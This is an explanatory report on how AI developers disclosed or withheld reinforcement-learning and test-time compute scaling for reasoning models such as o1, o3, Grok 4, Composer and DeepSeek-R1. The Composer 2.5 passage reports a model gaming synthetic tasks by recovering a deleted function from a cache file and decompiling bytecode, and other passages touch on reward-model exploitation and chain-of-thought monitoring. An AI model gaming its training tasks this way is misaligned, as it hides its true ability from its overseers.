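Nearly all of these experiments use questions with a short answer or a program to test. These questions are easy to score, and they are also the ones on which extra attempts help most. Villalobos and Atkinson doubted that many economically important tasks would have easy and reliable checks, and suggested hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. A curve from contest mathematics does not show how much extra compute would improve legal advice or a research plan, where judging an answer may take as much skill as producing one.

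Applying the numbers to the most capable commercial models is harder still. The 2024 experiments used models that had not been trained to write long chains of thought. The 2025 comparison included models that had, but the effect of longer chains varied between them, possibly because of details of reinforcement learning that the largest companies do not disclose. The Hex exchange rate also changed with the strength of the players. To measure the rate for a frontier model, researchers would need many versions of that model trained with different amounts of compute, as Jones had for Hex. Outside researchers can buy more samples or a longer chain from a finished model, but only its developer has the earlier versions.

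## What developers published about their own models and what they withheld

OpenAI could test earlier versions of o1, and it published two plots of accuracy against compute. Over the next year and a half, xAI and Cursor released compute comparisons for their own models. These announcements mostly gave ratios, such as ten times the previous model's compute, rather than the number of FLOPs.

### The o1 plots of 12 September 2024

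OpenAI's o1 announcement showed the two plots side by side. The vertical axis of both is pass@1 on AIME, the share of contest problems o1 got right with a single answer. The left plot's horizontal axis is training compute, which OpenAI equated in the text with reinforcement learning, and the right plot's is test-time compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and the points in each plot lie close to a straight line.

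Neither horizontal axis has numbers on it, but Ord worked out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that each covers almost exactly a hundredfold range, and a 2025 version of the figure with relative units confirmed this. By his reading, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% in the left-hand plot (RL compute) and from roughly 20% to 80% in the right-hand plot (test-time compute), so a tenfold increase in RL compute improved accuracy less than the same increase in test-time compute.

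The plots don't show the number of FLOPs at which either range starts, how large the model was, or how OpenAI varied the compute it used per question. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this method "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", but did not say what they were. The GPT-4 report also omitted absolute compute, but unlike the o1 announcement, it included forecasts that could be checked against GPT-4's results.

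One day later, ARC Prize, the organisation behind a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, published its own tests and its reading of the plots in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It pointed out that a straight line of this kind is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. Brute-force search with a reliable checker produces similar curves. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, had already found the same relationship with GPT-4o, an ordinary model, by having it write up to 2,048 programs per puzzle and checking each one against the puzzle's examples. ARC Prize guessed that o1 searched or backtracked over its reasoning, and that its training rewards came from automatic checks in mathematics and code and from human labels elsewhere. OpenAI's announcement contained too little information to confirm or rule out either guess.

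Customers couldn't reproduce the right-hand plot either, because at launch OpenAI fixed the amount of test-time compute and did not tell developers where on the curve the setting lay. ARC Prize objected that a single benchmark score means little for a model whose accuracy depends on how much compute it uses. On ARC Prize's public puzzles, o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day, scored 21.2% and took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and took 0.3 minutes.

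### The scores behind the plots

The plots describe the full o1, which OpenAI did not release until 5 December. These are some of the scores from the announcement:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one sample | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, vote of 64 samples | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one sample | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 samples | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
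| MMLU, one sample | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), Elo rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

OpenAI also drew 1,000 samples for each AIME problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function, which raised o1's score to 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15. That is above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Drawing 64 samples had added nine points to the single-answer score, and drawing 1,000 added about nineteen. The open experiments had found that voting alone usually stalls after about a hundred samples, so the scoring function probably accounts for much of the gain beyond 64. OpenAI did not describe how it built the function.

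AIME was a favourable choice for the plots because it shows the largest gain over GPT-4o of any accuracy score in the announcement's table. On GPQA Diamond, voting added less than one point to o1's score, and on MMLU the full o1 did slightly worse than o1-preview. Curves for those tests would have been much flatter in places. The AIME baseline is also a little uncertain, because GPT-4o's score is 12% in the announcement's text but 9.3% for one sample in the table.

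OpenAI's programming results include another measurement of test-time compute. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, which allowed ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit, using the public test cases, tests it had generated itself and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average.

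The score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold, with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection. The comparable figure is the 156 points from random choice, which also involved no selection. Increasing submissions two-hundredfold added 206 points, or about 90 for each tenfold increase if the rise was even. Good selection among 50 programs added 57 points. The larger run resembles a coverage measurement because the contest's official tests identify the correct program among the thousands submitted.

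### The decision to hide o1's reasoning

OpenAI printed several of o1-preview's chains of thought in the announcement as examples, but showed users only a summary written by a model. It said it made this decision after considering user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

OpenAI explained only the last of these at any length. If a chain of thought is legible and faithful to how the model reaches its answer, the developer can read it for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. The model has to be free to write what it otherwise would, because training the chain to follow company policy or please users could remove the warning signs and leave the behaviour in place. But a chain without that training may contain text that the company doesn't want users to see, so OpenAI chose not to train the chain in this way and to hide it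 from users.

The argument depends on the chain being faithful, which OpenAI presented as an assumption. It also doesn't justify withholding raw chains from outside researchers, who could look for the same warning signs while the chains stayed hidden from the general public. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported good results from teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in the chain of thought. This seems to conflict with its claim that it "cannot train any policy compliance" onto the chain. Both could be true if OpenAI taught the rules through examples and then rewarded only the answers, but it did not discuss this.

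OpenAI didn't say what the competitive advantage was. It was probably worried about distillation, since a rival could collect the chains of thought and train its own model to imitate them. Evidence that such data is valuable soon appeared. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on data from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini, before either company began reinforcement learning on its model. Both models then reached impressive scores with comparatively little RL compute.

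OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the chain of thought had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain in its answer.

### The o3 chart

OpenAI extended the training curve in April 2025, in the livestream that introduced o3. The new AIME chart covers three orders of magnitude of training compute for o1 and one more for o3. Ord estimates that accuracy rose from about 26% to about 88% over the whole range. The finished o3 used ten times the training compute of the finished o1, and OpenAI released it only four months after o1.

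The presenters did not say what kind of compute the chart measured. Epoch AI inferred that it was most likely RL compute. The lowest point on the chart, the earliest version of o1, had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about a quarter of the problems. If the axis had measured total training compute, that version would have had almost no pretraining and would have been very poor at contest mathematics.

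The reasoning is persuasive, but the tenfold figure is still a ratio between two unknown quantities. Epoch AI adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company counts the compute in RL training. OpenAI also has not disclosed how much compute it used on experiments to find suitable problems and scoring methods before the main run. If those experiments used a lot, the curve understates the compute needed to get from o1 to o3.

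As far as Ord knew in November 2025, OpenAI had not published RL training curves for any other benchmark. It disclosed more about test-time compute, and its launch material for o3 and GPT-5 includes charts that compare successive models at several levels of it. For example, the charts compare GPT-5 with o3 on GPQA Diamond and on the software faults in SWE-bench. Those curves would also be harder to keep secret, because customers who can vary the setting can measure the results.

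### xAI's comparison with pretraining

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and disclosed how its RL compute compared with pretraining. A chart in the launch video has bars for successive Grok models, with pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange. For Grok 4 the two are about equal. This is a chart of what xAI spent, so it contains no information about how much performance the extra RL compute bought.

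xAI explained the increase in its written announcement. While working on an earlier reasoning model, Grok 3 Reasoning, it "noticed scaling trends" which suggested that it could do much more reinforcement learning. It then ran the training for Grok 4 on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. By its account, xAI used a trend measured on one model to decide how to allocate compute for the next, as OpenAI had used its 2020 scaling analysis for GPT-3.

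The spoken claims from the launch are harder to use. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. According to R&D World, Musk described a tenfold increase in training from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If these reports are right and Grok 4 used equal compute for RL and pretraining, total compute could have risen tenfold only if pretraining compute had also risen tenfold. If pretraining compute had stayed the same, the total would have risen by a factor of about 1.8. Musk's figure may well refer to something narrower than total training compute.

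Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, said at the launch that Grok 4 had ten times the RL compute of any rival model. xAI's rivals did not publish their RL compute, so nobody could verify the claim from public information.

### Cursor and the Composer models

Cursor, a smaller company that makes a code editor, published the clearest written statement that training after pretraining had overtaken pretraining in compute. It builds its own programming models, called Composer, by further training already pretrained models. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (9 February 2026), Cursor said it had scaled reinforcement learning twenty times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had now used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

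Post-training can include more than reinforcement learning, so the statement does not quite mean that RL compute alone exceeded pretraining compute. Given the twentyfold increase, RL was probably most of the total. If it was nearly all of it, Composer 1 had already used RL compute equal to at least about 5% of pretraining compute. Cursor did not name the base model in the announcement, and readers can't convert the ratio into FLOPs without knowing how much compute its pretraining used.

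The announcement includes a chart showing that performance on Cursor's internal benchmark of real programming problems keeps rising with more RL. Cursor concluded that developers can keep scaling RL for coding "with predictable intelligence improvements". The chart is evidence of continued improvement, but predictability is a stronger claim, and Cursor published no advance forecast to support it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurements, because the benchmark is internal.

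Cursor later became much more open about its methods. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes a report covering the full training process, which started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, explains a change to the reward signal. A rollout may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single score at the end makes it hard to tell which step went wrong. If the model tries to call a tool that does not exist, for example, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. The rest of the rollout still counts towards the ordinary reward.

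Cursor also described how it created harder problems once the model was solving most of the existing ones. In one approach, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working codebase that has a large set of tests. The model being trained has to rebuild the feature, and the tests provide the verifiable reward. Composer 2.5 used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Some of the tasks had shortcuts. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. A rising reward curve can therefore partly reflect skill at finding flaws in the tasks. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools, but outsiders could not have seen them in a plot of the reward.

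### Disclosures compared

The table compares what four developers released about their reasoning models. DeepSeek is the main exception to the general secrecy, and outside teams had a better chance of rebuilding its R1 model than any of the others.

| | OpenAI (o1, o3) | xAI (Grok 3, Grok 4) | Cursor (Composer 1.5 to 2.5) | DeepSeek (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | No | No | Yes, from Composer 2 | Yes |
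| Task data | No | Main subjects only | Some task types described | Described, not released |
| Reward design | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| RL compute | Ratio of o3 to o1 | Ratios to pretraining and to Grok 3 | Ratio to Composer 1; comparison of post-training with pretraining | Enough detail for an outside estimate |
| Training curve | AIME only, no absolute units | Trends mentioned | Internal benchmark | Accuracy by training step |
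| Raw chain of thought | A few examples; summaries otherwise | Partly, for Grok 3 | Not covered in the launch posts | Yes |
| Weights | No | Not at launch | No, but the later base model is open | Yes |

OpenAI's column applies only to o1 and o3. The company has also released the GPT-OSS family of models, whose weights anyone can download. *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes that reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 3 used mainly mathematics and coding problems, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card or an account of how it had built the model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining data and the fine-tuning data for Cursor's Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

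Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether he had particular models in mind. Ord tried to check whether OpenAI's pattern held at other leading companies, but found that they often treated training curves as confidential.

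Anyone can run an open-weight model and measure its test-time scaling, but repeating its reinforcement learning also requires the training problems and their scoring rules. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that only a small number of models came with training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

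### Google DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in 2022 with coefficients that rivals could use directly in their own plans. By April 2025, the Financial Times was reporting that Google DeepMind, as the company had become, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its transformer papers, which from 2017 onwards introduced the network design that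 nearly all language models use.

The rules most affected work that might reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. An embargoed paper may still appear, but six months is a long delay in this field. OpenAI released o3, which used ten times the RL compute of o1, four months after releasing o1.

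DeepMind may have lost staff because of the policy. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks hiring through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki suggests that the tighter rules made DeepMind less attractive to research-minded staff. The timing is consistent with this, but current and former employees gave Nolan many other reasons, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

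The departures also make an embargo less effective. In the twelve months before the August 2026 report, 25% of those who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Researchers take what they have learned with them, including which training runs worked, so competitors can learn some of what DeepMind holds back. Academics and smaller companies depend more on published papers and may have to wait.

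### What the transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models, using 100 indicators worth one point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

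Part of the fall may come from changes in method. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. In 2024 every company assessed submitted a report on itself. In 2025 the researchers collected the information on six of the 13 companies themselves, and companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, reported its training compute in 2024 as 6 × 10²³ FLOPs but did not disclose the figure for its 2025 entry. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, these two ranked highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

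Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the model behind each transparency score, and several are reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Training compute and training data were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* adds that OpenAI, Google and xAI scored zero for basic information about the model itself. One indicator covers whether users can see the intermediate tokens, which include the chain of thought. Others cover the compute for the final training run and the total including experiments, but none covers RL compute separately, so a company could earn the point for total compute without disclosing the split between pretraining and RL.

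The overall scores are also a poor guide to whether anyone could rebuild a model. DeepSeek released R1's weights and enough about its training for Epoch AI to estimate the RL compute, yet Wan and colleagues place DeepSeek in the same middle group as OpenAI. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the three most influential open developers in the index, average 30 points. More than a third of the indicators concern what happens once a model is in use, such as usage statistics, government contracts and whistleblower protections. Those disclosures matter to customers and regulators but would do little to help a team reproduce R1's reinforcement learning.

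## How outside teams rebuilt the method

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1 and about six weeks after the full o1 came out. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% and OpenAI's December version of o1 scored 79.2%. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 led on six of them, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025).

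DeepSeek reached nearly the same scores as OpenAI without the details OpenAI had withheld, so those details can't have been necessary. The two companies may have used different methods, but DeepSeek described its own in enough detail to show that a capable team needed little to reach such scores.

### From a base model to R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. This base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The team first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions. Each training step went as follows:

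1. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems in mathematics, programming, science or logic. A short template told it to put its reasoning first and its answer second.
2. A program scored every rollout. It gave one reward for a correct answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another of equal weight for following the template.
3. The training procedure compared each rollout's score with the scores of the other 15 attempts at the same problem and updated the parameters accordingly.

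The team ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. It left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because it had found that a model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes over a long training run.

### The arithmetic of GRPO

DeepSeek's algorithm for step 3 is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which its researchers had published in 2024. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the algorithm gives rollout i an advantage of

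A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training strongly raises the probability of the correct attempt and slightly lowers the probability of each failure. If all four rewards are equal, every difference from the mean is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

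Rare results have the largest effect. In a group of 16 rollouts with only one correct, the correct rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If 15 are correct, the one failure gets −3.87 and each correct rollout gets +0.26.

This arithmetic also explains why the base model matters. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all 16 rollouts will fail about 85% of the time, compared with about 5% if it solves the problem once in six attempts. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, according to the supplement to the team's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method began to work well when the team moved to models of 32 billion parameters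 and more.

The advantage then enters the quantity that training maximises, averaged over the rollouts:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here ρ is the rollout's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The two models differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them for 16 successive updates. The clip function limits ρ to a range around 1, which removes the incentive to keep raising a good rollout's probability based on one batch. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

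An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this is especially difficult with a long chain of thought, because the model may later reverse what it wrote earlier. GRPO saves memory and compute by using the group's average score instead of a second model. GRPO wasn't essential to the result, though. In DeepSeek's test on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO at its usual setting did much worse than GRPO but nearly caught up after careful tuning.

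### Accuracy and length during training

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote among its answers reached 86.7%. On the easier problems in MATH, its accuracy soon reached about 90 to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

The rollouts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Epoch AI estimated that they averaged about 4,000 tokens over the training shown in the January version of the paper, and about 8,000 by the end of that training. Guo and colleagues counted words associated with checking and correction, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on and became common after step 8,000.

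The developers attribute the longer reasoning solely to the model's own adaptation. But at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that accuracy and response length both jumped at that point. The reward for correct answers may have taught the model to use the extra tokens, but only within the limit the developers set.

DeepSeek plots accuracy against training steps, which used more compute as the rollouts lengthened. Epoch AI describes the rise in accuracy as roughly a straight line against the logarithm of steps, similar to OpenAI's left-hand plot for o1. This supports the general pattern but doesn't show how much accuracy improves for a given increase in compute. DeepSeek's main analysis of test-time compute shows only that R1 writes more tokens on harder problems, so it doesn't reproduce OpenAI's right-hand plot.

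### The later supervised stages

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained R1 in four stages. Within days, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* described those stages.

The team began with a few thousand worked examples. It kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, had people and a language model rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained the base model to imitate the results, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The team then ran a round of reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, but added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.

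The developers then used that model to generate solutions to many more problems and kept the correct ones. They combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and ordinary requests. Learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When DeepSeek trained longer against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, argues that preference rewards became feasible at this stage because earlier stages had already established the model's reasoning.

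| Test | R1-Zero | After the first examples | After the first RL round | After the 800,000 examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on GPQA Diamond. The later training stages mostly improved programming and produced answers that people would want to read. R1-Zero, the simplest version of the method, had already come close to o1 in contest mathematics.

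### Published and unpublished parts

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, along with code for running them and a sample of data. It did not release the full set of training problems, the 800,000 examples or the pretraining data.

The paper's figures for the number of training problems are hard to reconcile. At 32 problems per step, 10,400 steps use about 333,000 problems, and Guo and colleagues say this was 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a collection of about 208,000 problems, but their table of reasoning data lists only about 80,000.

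The paper also describes two approaches that failed. DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score individual steps, but found it difficult to define a step or judge whether one was correct. It also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, but language offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team couldn't train a reliable model to guide the search. ARC Prize had guessed from the o1 plots that OpenAI's model searched over its reasoning. DeepSeek matched o1's scores without such a search, so rivals who acted on that guess could have used a lot of compute on a difficult approach they didn't need.

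Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees for *Nature*, said in Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* (2025) that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Huan Sun of Ohio State University said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

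### Reconciling the cost estimates

Published figures for R1's RL compute range from less than 4% to about 20% of pretraining compute. They measure different things, and the highest relies on a guess that turned out to be wrong.

| Estimate | Training covered | Amount | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early 2025 | First RL stage | 6.1 × 10²³ FLOPs | About 20% of FLOPs |
| Khatri and colleagues | R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% |
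| Guo and colleagues | R1-Zero, example data and R1 | 147,000 GPU-hours | About 5.5% of GPU-hours |

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the second figure as a share of compute, but it matches a share of chip time. DeepSeek's pretraining took about 2.66 million hours on H800 chips, and 100,000 hours is 3.76% of that. Guo and colleagues report 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the examples and 41,000 for the later training of R1. At $2 an hour, the total is $294,000. This excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, salaries and preliminary experiments, including those on a 30-billion-parameter model.

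Epoch AI made its estimate before DeepSeek had published the number of rollouts per step. It borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 problems with 64 rollouts each, and warned that this was the largest uncertainty in the calculation. DeepSeek actually used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, so each step had 1/128 as many rollouts as Epoch AI had assumed. The reported chip time also rules out the estimate, because the hardware could have performed only about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOPs in 101,000 hours at its full 8-bit speed, and no training run comes near full speed.

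With the true number of rollouts and an average length of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI's method gives very roughly 10²² FLOPs, well under 1% of pretraining. Reinforcement learning's share of chip time is higher than its share of FLOPs because chips do less arithmetic per hour while generating text. In its cost calculations, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% in pretraining. On those assumptions, R1-Zero's reported chip hours would come to 2 × 10²² to 7 × 10²² FLOPs, somewhat more than the rollout-based estimate but far less than the original one.

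These corrections make R1 stronger evidence that secrecy gave little protection. The main reinforcement-learning run cost about $200,000 in chip time, consistent with Amodei's January 2025 remark that spending on this stage was still small. Many organisations could have paid for such a run, though far fewer had a base model as good as DeepSeek's.

### Kimi k1.5 and DAPO

Moonshot, like DeepSeek, followed OpenAI. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes both DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 as having learned to improve their chains of thought through reinforcement learning. The Kimi team penalised long rollouts, a choice that Khatri and colleagues cite, while DeepSeek let R1-Zero's rollouts grow up to the length limit.

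DAPO, an openly published recipe from 2025, changes a part of GRPO that can cause training to stall. GRPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, with the same limit above and below 1. With a limit of 20%, a token that has a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before the incentive to raise it disappears, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. Common choices become more common, and the rollouts grow alike. When all the attempts at a problem are nearly identical, they tend to earn the same reward, and the model then learns nothing from them. DAPO sets the upper and lower limits separately, so a developer can give unlikely tokens more room to rise without also allowing larger falls.

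DAPO also changes the averaging, weighting every problem equally, while GRPO weights every rollout equally. With changes like these, outside teams were improving DeepSeek's algorithm as well as reproducing it. Khatri and colleagues describe DAPO's clipping as a widely adopted default, and they later included DAPO in their comparison of recipes. They started their own recipe from GRPO with DAPO's clipping and without the penalty D, as several large training projects had done.

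### Distillation as a second route

A team with access to a reasoning model can skip most of this by training another model to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on its 800,000 examples. It also trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distillation, so the two methods can be compared directly.

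| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

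The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning in every test. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model also beat the latter on AIME, but did worse on the science questions. DeepSeek could have improved the distilled models further with reinforcement learning but left that to others.

The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of the text in DeepSeek's pretraining. A rival that obtained similar reasoning chains could therefore copy much of the ability with only a short training run.

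The savings shrink when a developer wants broad ability instead of high scores on a few tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compared the distilled Qwen models with ordinary ones and found that distillation could replace several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, and over a hundred times as much on MATH. It tentatively estimated a several-fold saving across a wide range of tasks. It also cites the analyst Nathan Lambert's view that developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning to produce models that reason well in many settings. Distillation also requires someone to have already built a stronger model to imitate.

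### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

News reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek did this, R1 would be weaker evidence that an outside team could rebuild the method on its own.

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but said it had not added such material on purpose. The data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, so these pages could not have included o1's reasoning. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, which would have limited what anyone could copy later.

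The supplement describes another test with Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's fine-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Since the base model predates o1, its gains can't have come from o1 outputs in its pretraining data. This is good evidence that the method works without copying, but it can't show what was in R1's training data.

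Sun called DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and another of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought that replications by other laboratories had made it fairly clear that the recipe itself was effective. Without the training data, nobody outside DeepSeek can settle whether it used OpenAI examples.

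Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI, which treats the distillation as an accusation and not an established fact, reports that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, over twenty times as many as in DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The evidence for such a claim is mostly in the accusing company's usage records, which outsiders can't inspect. DeepSeek's answer to the *Nature* referees was about R1 and OpenAI, so it doesn't settle Anthropic's later charge. If that charge is right, access to Claude's outputs helped these companies keep up after they knew how to train reasoning models.

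### What outsiders needed

Earlier open research supplied a large part of R1. GRPO and the practice of rewarding correct answers were published before o1, so OpenAI's secrecy could not keep them from rivals. Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024, and that the hardest part was building a base model good enough for reinforcement learning to work.

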